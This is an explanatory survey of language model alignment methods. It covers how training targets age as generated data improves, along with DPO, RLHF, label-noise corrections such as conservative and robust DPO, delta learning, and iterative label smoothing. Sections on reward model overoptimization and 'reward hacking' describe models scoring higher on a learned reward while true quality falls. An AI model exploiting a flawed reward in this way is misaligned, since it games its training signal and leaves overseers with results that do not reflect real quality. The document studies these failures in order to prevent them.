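# Revising Training Targets During Language Model Alignment as the Quality of Generated Data Changes

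## What a training target is and why it can go out of date

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, makes the model fluent and gives it a great deal of knowledge, but likely text is not always helpful or safe. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of the behaviour people want, a stage called alignment. People write some of these examples, and the rest are generated data, which the model or an earlier version of it has written.

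The quality of generated data changes as the model changes. An answer that ranked among the model's best at the start of training may later fall well below the model's usual standard, but a dataset built at the start still uses that answer as a target. In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, Song (2026) contrasts pre-training text, which is a fixed collection, with alignment data, which depends on the model that helps produce it. Researchers disagree about what to do. Some revise labels, answers or weights during training, while others build the dataset once and leave it unchanged.

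A training target is what the loss pushes the model towards on one example. The loss is a number that measures how far the model is from matching the example, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The target may be an answer to imitate, a preference between two answers, or a weight that sets how much either counts.

### Demonstrations and preference pairs

The simplest target is a demonstration, a prompt together with one answer for the model to imitate. Training on demonstrations goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning. Its loss grows whenever the model gives little probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word) of the demonstrated answer:

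$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log P_\theta(y_i^{j}\mid x_i, y_i^{<j})$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i^{j}$ is the $j$-th token of its answer, $y_i^{<j}$ is the tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the model gives it a probability of 0.1. The formula doesn't take the quality of the answer into account, so training pushes the model to imitate a mediocre demonstration as strongly as an excellent one.

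A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Usually, the fine-tuned model writes two answers and a judge picks the better one. The judge may be a person, another language model, a reward model (described below) or the trained model itself. Researchers call the two answers "chosen" and "rejected" and write them $y_w$ and $y_l$, for winner and loser.

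To learn from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how they arise. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also apply to sports results. It gives every answer a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference matters. Equal scores give even odds, a difference of 1 gives the better answer a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95 per cent.

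Developers cannot observe the hidden scores, so they estimate them with a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer on top. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. The difference between the two scores is the reward gap. Because the loss compares only answers to the same prompt, adding a constant to every score on that prompt changes no prediction. A score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not establish which answer is better, which limits methods that use reward scores to revise targets.

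### Two ways to train on preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model in the judge's place. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In this expression, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model (the reference model), and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' answer probabilities differ. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

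Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops both the separate reward model and the sampling during training. The derivation starts from the expression above, whose best possible solution has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that everything sums to one. Solving that equation for $r$ gives the reward as $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the optimal model's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley-Terry formula, where only differences count, the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

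$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The sum runs over the $N$ preference pairs in the dataset. The quantity $\hat r(y)$ is the reward that the language model itself implies for an answer. It compares the answer's probability under the model in training with its probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ has the same role as before. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the chosen answer's probability and halved the rejected one's, the expression inside $\sigma$ is about 0.14. This corresponds to a preference of only 53 per cent, so minimizing the loss continues to raise the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

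DPO scales each pair's contribution to the gradient by $\sigma(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w))$. This factor starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly, so a pair's influence changes during training even when the dataset's answers and labels stay fixed. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the factor could make the model produce degenerate output.

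### How a target ages

An invented example shows how a training target can go out of date. The prompt asks why bread goes stale. In round one (a round is one cycle of generating answers, judging them and training on the result), the model writes answer A, which says that bread dries out and belongs in a closed bag, and answer B, which says that bread goes stale because it is old. The judge correctly labels A "better". By round three the model usually writes something like answer C, which says that the starch slowly recrystallises, even in a closed bag and faster in a fridge, so it is best to freeze what you will not eat soon. If B, A and C have hidden scores of 0, 1 and 3, then under the Bradley-Terry model A beats B 73 per cent of the time but beats C only 12 per cent of the time.

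If A serves as a demonstration, supervised fine-tuning in round three raises the probability of an answer worse than the one the model would have written anyway. Using A in a preference pair does less harm. A is still better than B in round three, and DPO's shrinking factor reduces the pair's influence once the model ranks it correctly. But that factor depends only on whether the model ranks A above B, and by round three the useful comparison is between C and a rival to C. The dataset does not contain that comparison.

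Researchers call data "on-policy" when its answers come from the current version of the model. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is the model that acts. A and B were on-policy in round one but no longer are in round three. *SAIL* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, describes the same growing gap between a dataset collected beforehand and the behaviour of a model that keeps updating. For language models, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) states that DPO on fixed data can reach only behaviour that the starting model and the preference data already support well.

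*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) reports that on-policy sampling, which trains the model on answers it currently generates, generally helps. It helps most when the highest-reward answers are ones the starting model is unlikely to produce. It helped even when the reward model was trained on the same preference pairs that the fixed-data methods used, so new answers can be useful without new human judgements.

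The judge can go out of date as well. A reward model learns from answers of a certain kind, and training then moves the language model towards answers of another kind. Past some point the scores go on rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a substitute for human judges. They let a large reward model of 6 billion parameters define true quality, had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised language models against the small ones. The true score rose and then declined. For reinforcement learning it followed the curve

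$$R(d) = d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the divergence from the starting model and $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers fitted. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, beyond which further training does harm.

More comparison data gave better true scores and less overoptimization, though with fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The divergence penalty acted much like stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their "true" score was itself a model's output, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than any particular number.

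Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats Gao and colleagues' experiment as the closest prior work and notes that they found no explicit law for the effect of dataset size.

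### What can move

Reinforcement learning already generates new answers at every step. PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF, trains on answers the current model has just written. So does GRPO, which, as Song explains, samples a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In iterative DPO, the current model also writes new pairs of answers each round, and a judge labels them. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes this method as an attempt to close the gap with RLHF. Since anyone with enough compute can generate new answers, the open question is what else should be updated during training.

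New answers do not always replace the old ones. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* sets out a protocol in which each round adds its new pair to the dataset and trains the next model on all of it. Answers A and B would still be in the dataset in round three, along with their label.

Four things are open to revision, and the bread example can hold all of them:

- The label: the pair A and B stays, but the verdict flips or softens.
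- The answer: C takes A's place as the demonstration.
- The weight: A stays as a demonstration but counts for less.
- The rule that chooses the loss: two answers of similar quality both serve as answers to imitate, while two of very different quality go into a loss that raises one and lowers the other.

Labels and weights are easy to confuse. A soft label is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how far to trust a preference. Giving a preference pair a soft label of 0.5 trains the model towards indifference between the two answers, whereas giving it a weight of zero removes it from training.

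### Where the idea comes from

Changing training targets to help a model learn is older than language model alignment. The practice developed in image classification, where annotators mislabel some images and a network with enough capacity will memorise the errors.

Label smoothing is the mildest version. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, a 2015 paper on image recognition, replaced the usual target, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, with

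$$q'(k) = (1-\varepsilon)\,q(k)+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

where $q(k)$ is the original target for class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. With 1,000 classes and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the correct class gets 0.9001 and every other class 0.0001. Error on the ImageNet benchmark fell by about 0.2 percentage points. For a preference pair, which has two possible outcomes, the same $\varepsilon$ would turn a label of 1 into 0.95. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) observes that smoothing gives the same label distribution, on average, as flipping labels at random. It spreads one fixed dose of doubt over every example, with no attempt to find out which labels deserve it, and the dose never changes during training.

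A slightly earlier method does change its targets. In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) recomputed the target for every small batch of examples as a mixture of the given label and the network's current prediction. They reasoned that a network's predictions deserve more trust as it improves. The mixture rewards confident predictions, whereas label smoothing restrains them. Reed and colleagues warned that too much scepticism towards the labels could produce a "delusional agent". This warning applies at least as strongly to a language model that judges its own answers.

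Progressive label correction puts a brake on that risk. The procedure of Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise*, runs as follows for two classes:

1. Train the classifier on the noisy labels for a short warm-up, before it begins to memorise the errors.
2. Flip a label only where the classifier disagrees with it and has confidence above a high threshold.
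3. Retrain on the corrected labels, and repeat until no label changes.
4. Lower the threshold a little and go back to correcting.

The confident predictions form what Zhang and colleagues call a pure region, where the classifier already agrees with the best possible one. Each pass extends this region. They prove that nearly all the final labels are correct if data is unlimited and label noise stays low on clear-cut cases, however high the noise is near the boundary between classes.

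Label enhancement addresses a different problem, which is that a single label is too coarse even when it is correct. A photograph of a harbour shows water, boats and sky in different degrees, yet *Label Enhancement for Label Distribution Learning* (2018) notes that many training sets record only yes-or-no labels. Label enhancement tries to recover the degrees from these labels. *Generalized Label Enhancement with Sample Correlations* (2020) formally defines the task as converting each example's labels of 0 or 1 into graded weights that sum to 1. *Progressively Label Enhancement for Large Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Xu and Geng, 2024) later borrowed the term for weights computed from reward scores, and also borrowed the pure region and the falling threshold.

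The borrowing has a weak point. In image classification the right label never moves: a cat is a cat in every pass over the data, and Zhang and colleagues' proof relies on a fixed best classifier for the corrections to approach. In alignment on generated data the answers themselves change, and a label may need revising although it was correct when the judge gave it. Researchers have drawn five different conclusions about what should move:

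1. Nothing should, because a carefully built static dataset avoids the errors that every act of revision brings in.
2. The labels should move while the answers stay fixed, so that the model trusts a doubtful preference less.
3. The loss should depend on the measured quality gap between two newly generated answers, with imitation for close pairs and contrast for distant ones.
4. Better generated answers should replace weak demonstrations, after which supervised fine-tuning carries on as before, an approach known as iterative label refinement.
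5. The model should write new preference pairs each round and label them itself, so that answers and judge improve together.

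## The case for keeping the dataset fixed

Every revision of the training targets relies on a judge that can be wrong, while a static dataset needs a judge only once. Defenders of static datasets accept that some labels are mistaken and that the answers will become outdated, but they think both problems are easier to tolerate than targets that keep changing.

Part of the case is practical. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took UltraFeedback, a preference dataset from 2023, removed every answer written by a model about as strong as the ones they wanted to train, or stronger, and ran a new experiment on what remained. Other researchers can repeat and check that filtering, which is much harder when every training run generates its own data. A fixed dataset also needs to be labelled only once. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training language models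 after pre-training, starts from 271,000 prompts, and Geng and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4o judge the answers costs about $10,000. Song adds that training on the model's current answers is expensive and can become unstable when those answers are poor.

The other part concerns errors that reinforce themselves. Suppose that in round two the model from the bread example picks up the false idea that a fridge keeps bread fresh. If the model also judges its own answers, it may prefer the ones that recommend the fridge, train on them, and become more likely to repeat the mistake in round three. With a fixed dataset, the new mistake can't get into the labels. The dataset may well contain mistakes from the model that generated it, but their number doesn't grow, and a person who finds one can delete it and train again.

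### Living with wrong labels

The oldest remedy for bad labels is to select the data carefully. LIMA (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 hand-picked demonstrations, without any preference training. Human raters often liked the model's answers as much as those of far more heavily trained assistants. But nobody can check 271,000 preference pairs by hand, so later work leaves the wrong labels in the dataset and corrects for them in the loss.

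The correction starts from a simple picture of noise, in which each recorded preference has the same probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, of being the reverse of the true one. These reversals come on top of the ordinary disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model already allows for. Write $m=\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)$ for the difference between the rewards that the language model implies for the recorded winner and loser, so that DPO's loss on a pair is $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$. If the label may be reversed, the probability of seeing it is $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)$. The negative logarithm of this mixture is never larger than the mixture of the two negative logarithms, which gives a simple upper bound to minimise instead:

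$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023, gives every pair the soft label $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.15, the loss on a pair is lowest when the model prefers the recorded winner with 85 per cent probability, and training lowers any preference above that. A model that can memorise individual labels therefore can't become certain of the wrong ones.

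Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that this loss is biased: averaged over the random reversals, it doesn't equal the loss on clean labels. They looked for one that does. Take a weighted sum $a\,\ell(m)+b\,\ell(-m)$ and average it over the two ways in which the label might have come out. For the average to equal the clean loss, the weights must satisfy

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a+\varepsilon\,b=1,\qquad \varepsilon\,a+(1-\varepsilon)\,b=0$$

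and solving for $a$ and $b$ gives robust DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a noise rate of 0.15, robust DPO weights the loss for the original label by 1.21 and the loss for the reversed label by −0.21. Conservative DPO instead gives the reversed label's loss a positive weight.

Chowdhury and colleagues show that the gradients of the three losses differ only in the size of the push towards the recorded winner. DPO's push is $\sigma(-m)$, conservative DPO's is smaller by $\varepsilon$, and robust DPO's is larger by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At a noise rate of 0.15 the pushes are:

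| Model's preference for the recorded winner | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.26 |

Robust DPO responds to label noise by pushing harder on each pair, which offsets the effect of reversed labels. Suppose a model with no preference yet trains on a hundred similar pairs, 15 of which have reversed labels. Robust DPO gives 85 pushes of 0.71 in the right direction and 15 in the wrong direction, for a net push of 50, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, DPO gives a net push of 35 and conservative DPO about 25. If the model treats all the pairs alike, DPO eventually settles at a preference of 85 per cent, because the reversed labels already limit the preference. Conservative DPO discounts for the noise a second time and settles near 75 per cent.

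Robust DPO also has a weakness. At this noise rate, the gradient that widens the preference margin never falls below 0.21, so the loss has no minimum on a single pair, which the dataset labels in only one order. The correction depends on similar pairs with the opposite label to limit the margin, and they can't do this if the model learns each pair separately.

Chowdhury and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40 per cent of the labels reversed at random. This is exactly the kind of noise that robust DPO assumes, and its rate was known. A sentiment classifier, which had also supplied the original labels, scored the results. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while DPO on the noisy labels scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The second experiment trained Llama 2 7B on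 human preferences about chatbot answers, where the true noise rate is unknown. Robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51 per cent, DPO by 46 and conservative DPO by 39. The researchers tried four noise rates, kept the one at which robust DPO did best, and gave conservative DPO the same rate, so this comparison somewhat favours their own method.

Even when the loss corrects for noise, noisier data means that more pairs are needed to reach a given accuracy. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, which assumes a simplified model, a noise rate of $\varepsilon$ increases the bound on the error by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and the number of pairs needed by the square of that factor. A noise rate of 0.15 therefore roughly doubles the data requirement, and a rate of 0.4 multiplies it by 25.

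### Why weak answers can still teach

The corrections above address wrong labels but not answers that the model has outgrown, which are the more serious objection to a static dataset. The best reply to this objection is the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues. It holds that training on some natural preference pairs improves a model beyond the level of the better answer, even though that answer is no better than what the model already writes and imitating it would harm the model or at best not help. The model learns from the gap between the two answers, so neither needs to be good in absolute terms.

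In their simplest test, the researchers counted the bold section headings in a model's answers and treated more headings as better, a measure almost unrelated to quality. Llama 3.2 3B started at 5.9 headings per answer. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the count to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the count to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the count to 1.1, and when both answers had the same number of headings, the count hardly changed. The model had learned which way to move the count and had gone far beyond either example. This should worry anyone who trains on fixed pairs, because a preference for three headings over two doesn't show when more headings stop being an improvement.

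The filtered version of UltraFeedback showed the same pattern on real tasks. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it to imitate the chosen answers, which all came from weaker models, lowered the average to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

The largest test set weak pairs against Tülu 3's own preference data, in which large models write the answers and GPT-4o picks the winners. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, which has 8 billion parameters, and replaced everything else. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer, Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, and no judge looked at either:

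| Model | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, author of the chosen answers | 57.5 |
| Starting model | 57.2 |
| Starting model after DPO on the weak pairs | 63.4 |
| Starting model after DPO on Tülu 3's preference data | 63.0 |

The rule that the larger model's response wins agreed with GPT-4o on only 80.5 per cent of pairs. When the researchers had GPT-4o relabel the whole dataset, the average score fell slightly, to 62.9. The original labels did as well as the new ones with no correction in the loss, although about one in five was open to dispute, because on average they favoured the better response.

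Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Better chosen answers helped until they were about as good as those of the model being trained, and helped very little beyond that. Two datasets harmed performance. Both paired chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected answers from one of the next two sizes down. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are far better than anything the model can write, training it to avoid the rejected one suppresses good behaviour.

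They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier, where the reason is easy to see. Each classifier is a vector $\theta$, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and the correct vector $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of that angle. Preferring the labels of teacher $c$ over those of teacher $r$ moves the student, on average, in the direction

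$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Along the correct vector this step has length $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive whenever teacher $c$ is the more accurate, however poor both may be. The step also carries the teachers' errors with it. The student, whose own cosine is $\alpha_0$, improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,s$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers repeats the student's own errors. In a space of many dimensions, unrelated errors hardly overlap and $s$ is close to zero. With a student that is right 80 per cent of the time, teachers that are right 70 and 60 per cent of the time, and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of such teacher pairs improve the student.

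If this carries over to language models, a fixed set of weak answers can stay useful after the model has overtaken them. In round three of the bread example, the step from answer B to answer A still points towards naming a cause and giving advice on storage. This remains an inference, because Geng and colleagues did not test one dataset over several rounds of a model's improvement. Their theorem also suggests that the benefit fades as the student improves. The factor $1-\alpha_0^2$ falls from about 0.35 for a student that is right 80 per cent of the time to about 0.10 for one that is right 90 per cent.

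The condition on $s$ is a bigger problem for generated data. A model and an earlier version of itself share many of their errors, so $s$ need not be small. The closest experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its average score rose by only 0.4 points, from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers did worse, lowering the average by 1.2 points.

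### Which answers to pair

If training benefits mainly from the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers, a static dataset should use pairs with a wide gap. Under the simplest rule, called highest-against-lowest pairing or MaxMin, a judge scores several answers to each prompt, and the top answer becomes the chosen one and the bottom answer the rejected one. If the scores are 4.6, 4.1, 3.0 and 1.8, the answers scoring 4.6 and 1.8 form the pair, and the other two go unused. A wide gap also makes the label more reliable, because a judge seldom prefers the worse of two answers that are far apart in quality. The risk is that a score is sometimes extreme only because the judge made a large error.

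*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared a range of rules for pairing answers. Several came from research on duelling bandits, a family of methods for finding the best option through repeated comparisons. These did worse than choosing pairs at random, because they often paired two strong answers, and the model learned little from the contrast. Rules that chose pairs with a large gap in quality did much better.

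Reports differ on which rule won the comparison. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), who adopted highest-against-lowest pairing for their own models, write in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* that it was the strongest. The discussion of results in *ActiveUltraFeedback* instead singles out two of its own gap-seeking rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, and says that only one other rule, DeltaQwen, beat them for preference training. Both accounts favour wide gaps, and the evidence for wide gaps is stronger than the evidence for any one rule. However, a wide gap doesn't require a fixed dataset, since the same rules work on answers that the model has just written.

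### What the position has to concede

A single noise rate fits no real dataset well. Suppose half the pairs are clear-cut, with 2 per cent of labels reversed, and half are close calls, with 28 per cent reversed. The average is 15 per cent, so conservative DPO gives every pair a soft label of 0.85, which is too low for the clear-cut pairs and too high for the close calls. *RE-PO*, a training method for noisy preferences, starts from the objection that labels can't all be equally reliable because annotators vary in expertise and effort. Training on a fixed dataset can address part of this objection. *DPO-PRO*, for instance, penalises the model for being overconfident where the preference signal is weak, which treats pairs differently without changing any label, though it still needs some measure of how weak each signal is.

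Coverage is harder to fix because a static dataset doesn't change as the model's answers do. Robust DPO has this problem too, since Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the starting model's answers already cover the relevant range of behaviour. The usual repair, as Song describes it, is to weight each pair by how likely its answers are under the current model. The answers and labels stay fixed, but the weight is part of the training target and changes as the model does.

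Delta learning has a similar limit. When Geng and colleagues took their chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scored 11.4 points below the model they were training, the gain was 2.1 points, less than expected from the size of the gap. A model that keeps improving will eventually be that much better than any fixed set of answers.

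## The case for revising the labels while the answers stay fixed

A single noise rate applies equally to clear-cut preferences and close calls. An alternative is to keep every answer in the dataset but give each pair its own label, which changes during training without anyone writing new answers or rejudging old ones. The model being trained estimates how far to trust each label, on the assumption that what it has learned from thousands of pairs helps identify which individual judgments are doubtful.

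### Smoothing the labels after each epoch

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, start from a small example of how one bad label can ruin a reward model. Three answers to a prompt have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first two answers 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third answer has a 27 per cent chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, nothing in the data contradicts the result. The usual loss keeps falling as the reward model widens the gap between the two answers' scores, so the third answer's score rises without limit, and a language model trained on those scores learns to give an answer whose true score is 0.

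Their method revises the labels after each epoch, meaning each full pass through the data. Write $l_t$ for a pair's label after $t$ epochs. It starts at 1 if the judge preferred the first answer and at 0 otherwise. Write $p_t$ for the probability that the reward model then gives to the first answer being better. After each epoch the label becomes

$$l_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,l_t+\gamma\,p_{t+1}$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the label moves. In their neural network experiments $\gamma$ was 0.7.

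Take answers A and B from the bread example. Suppose that the reward model learns mostly from other pairs, so that its probability for A rises in the same way whichever answer the judge picked here:

| | Start | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's probability that A is better | – | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Label, if the judge picked A | 1 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Label, if the judge picked B | 0 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

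The mistaken label passes 0.5 in the second epoch, and from then on the pair trains the model toward the right preference. But after three epochs the judge's original verdict has a weight of only $0.3^3$, or about 3 per cent, in the label. The rest comes from the model's own predictions, which would have overwritten a correct label just as quickly if they had been wrong.

Rare comparisons move the reward little because the scores and the labels change at different speeds. Suppose that a share $c$ of all comparisons in the dataset concern one pair of answers, and that the first answer won a share $\mu$ of them. With a learning rate of $\alpha$, one step of training changes the difference $d$ between the two scores by

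$$\Delta d=\alpha c\,\big[\mu\,l+(1-\mu)(1-l)-p\big]$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the target for $p$. The target equals $\mu$, the recorded share of wins, when the label is 1, and one half when the label is one half. The label moves at speed $\gamma$ no matter how often the pair occurs, whereas the scores move at speed $\alpha c$.

In the three-answer example, let $\alpha$ be 1 and $\gamma$ be 0.01. For the frequent pair, the scores move about a hundred times as fast as the label, and they match the recorded share of wins before the label has changed much. For the rare pair, the label moves ten times as fast as the scores. It drops towards the reward model's initial probability of one half, and the target drops with it, so the scores slow down before they have moved far. The reward model ends up preferring the lucky third answer by only 51 per cent to 49.

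Given enough time, the labels of frequent pairs degrade too. Suppose that 80 per cent of verdicts favour the first answer and the reward model has learned this exactly. The label then drifts from 1 towards 0.8, which lowers the target to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. As the model learns the new target, the label drifts towards 0.68 and the target falls again. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a pair with mixed verdicts, this process settles only at a label of one half and no difference in score. Their guarantee for frequent pairs therefore holds only while $\gamma$ times the length of training stays well below 1, and a $\gamma$ of 0.7 breaks that condition within two epochs. In practice, they guarded against this by returning at the end of each epoch to the saved version of the model with the lowest error on separate validation data.

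To test the method, they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters as the ground truth, much as Gao and colleagues had done. They used it to relabel a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, then trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. With ordinary training, the reward models began to overfit after one or two epochs, but with smoothing their error on unseen comparisons kept falling. A small language model trained against the ordinary reward model got worse after a few thousand steps, as scored by the 6-billion-parameter model, while one trained against the smoothed reward model kept improving.

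These labels contained only random error. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may also contribute to overfitting and overoptimization, and smoothing can't remove a bias that the reward model has learned. Stopping after one epoch takes less computation and gives part of the benefit. In their simplified setting, a single training step from equal scores ranks the answers by wins minus losses, so an answer with one lucky win can't rank above an answer with a hundred more wins than losses, but the scores are still far from the true ones.

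### Returning doubtful pairs to the starting model

Indifference is a reasonable default for a reward model that starts with no preferences, but a language model usually behaves well before preference training begins, and bad labels can undo that. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage, both of which arise when the dataset contains few comparisons involving an answer. In Type I reward hacking, a poor answer looks good by chance and the model learns to give it. In Type II reward hacking, a good answer looks bad by chance and the model stops giving it.

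Their example of the second kind also has three answers, only one of them good, and a starting model that gives the good answer 58 per cent of the time. The good answer appears in a single comparison and loses. DPO then lowers its probability to 33 per cent, no better than picking at random. The chance of this happening is at least 10 per cent however large the dataset is, because the example makes the comparison rarer as the dataset grows. DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent the drop.

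Against Type I reward hacking, Rashidinejad and Tian propose a new loss called POWER (Preference Optimization via Weighted Entropy Robust Rewards). They derive it by maximising reward plus a weighted measure of the model's randomness, while assuming the least favourable reward function that still fits the preference data. In its practical form, training maximises the average over all pairs of

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}+\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\right]\right)+\eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

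where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens. Unlike DPO, POWER uses no reference model. It divides each log-probability by length, which discourages long answers, and its last term, with strength $\eta$, imitates the chosen answers. That term is the protection against Type I: raising the probability of the many well-tested chosen answers takes probability away from a rare answer with one lucky win. It does nothing for the good answer that lost its only comparison, whose probability POWER also lowers to 33 per cent.

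For that problem they add dynamic labels, and the combined method is POWER-DL. The derivation uses a simplified language model in which a training step has the same form as the equation for $\Delta d$ above. Now $d$ is the difference between the log-probabilities that the language model gives to the two answers, and $p=\sigma(d)$ is the preference this implies. The procedure for one pair is:

1. Find the label at which the pair would exert no pull on the model. Setting the brackets to zero and solving for $l$ gives the stationary label:

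$$\bar l_t=\frac{p_t-(1-\mu)}{\mu-(1-\mu)}$$

2. Move the current label part of the way there, starting from $l_0=1$:

$$l_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,l_t+\gamma\,\bar l_t$$

3. Train on the pair with the new label, and repeat.

If 80 per cent of recorded verdicts on a pair favour the first answer and the model is undecided, the stationary label is (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or 0.5. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, the label goes from 1 to 0.95, and the target for the model's preference drops from 80 to 77 per cent. If the model already preferred the first answer by 80 to 20, the stationary label would be 1 and nothing would change. This therefore avoids the steady drift towards indifference that occurs in iterative data smoothing.

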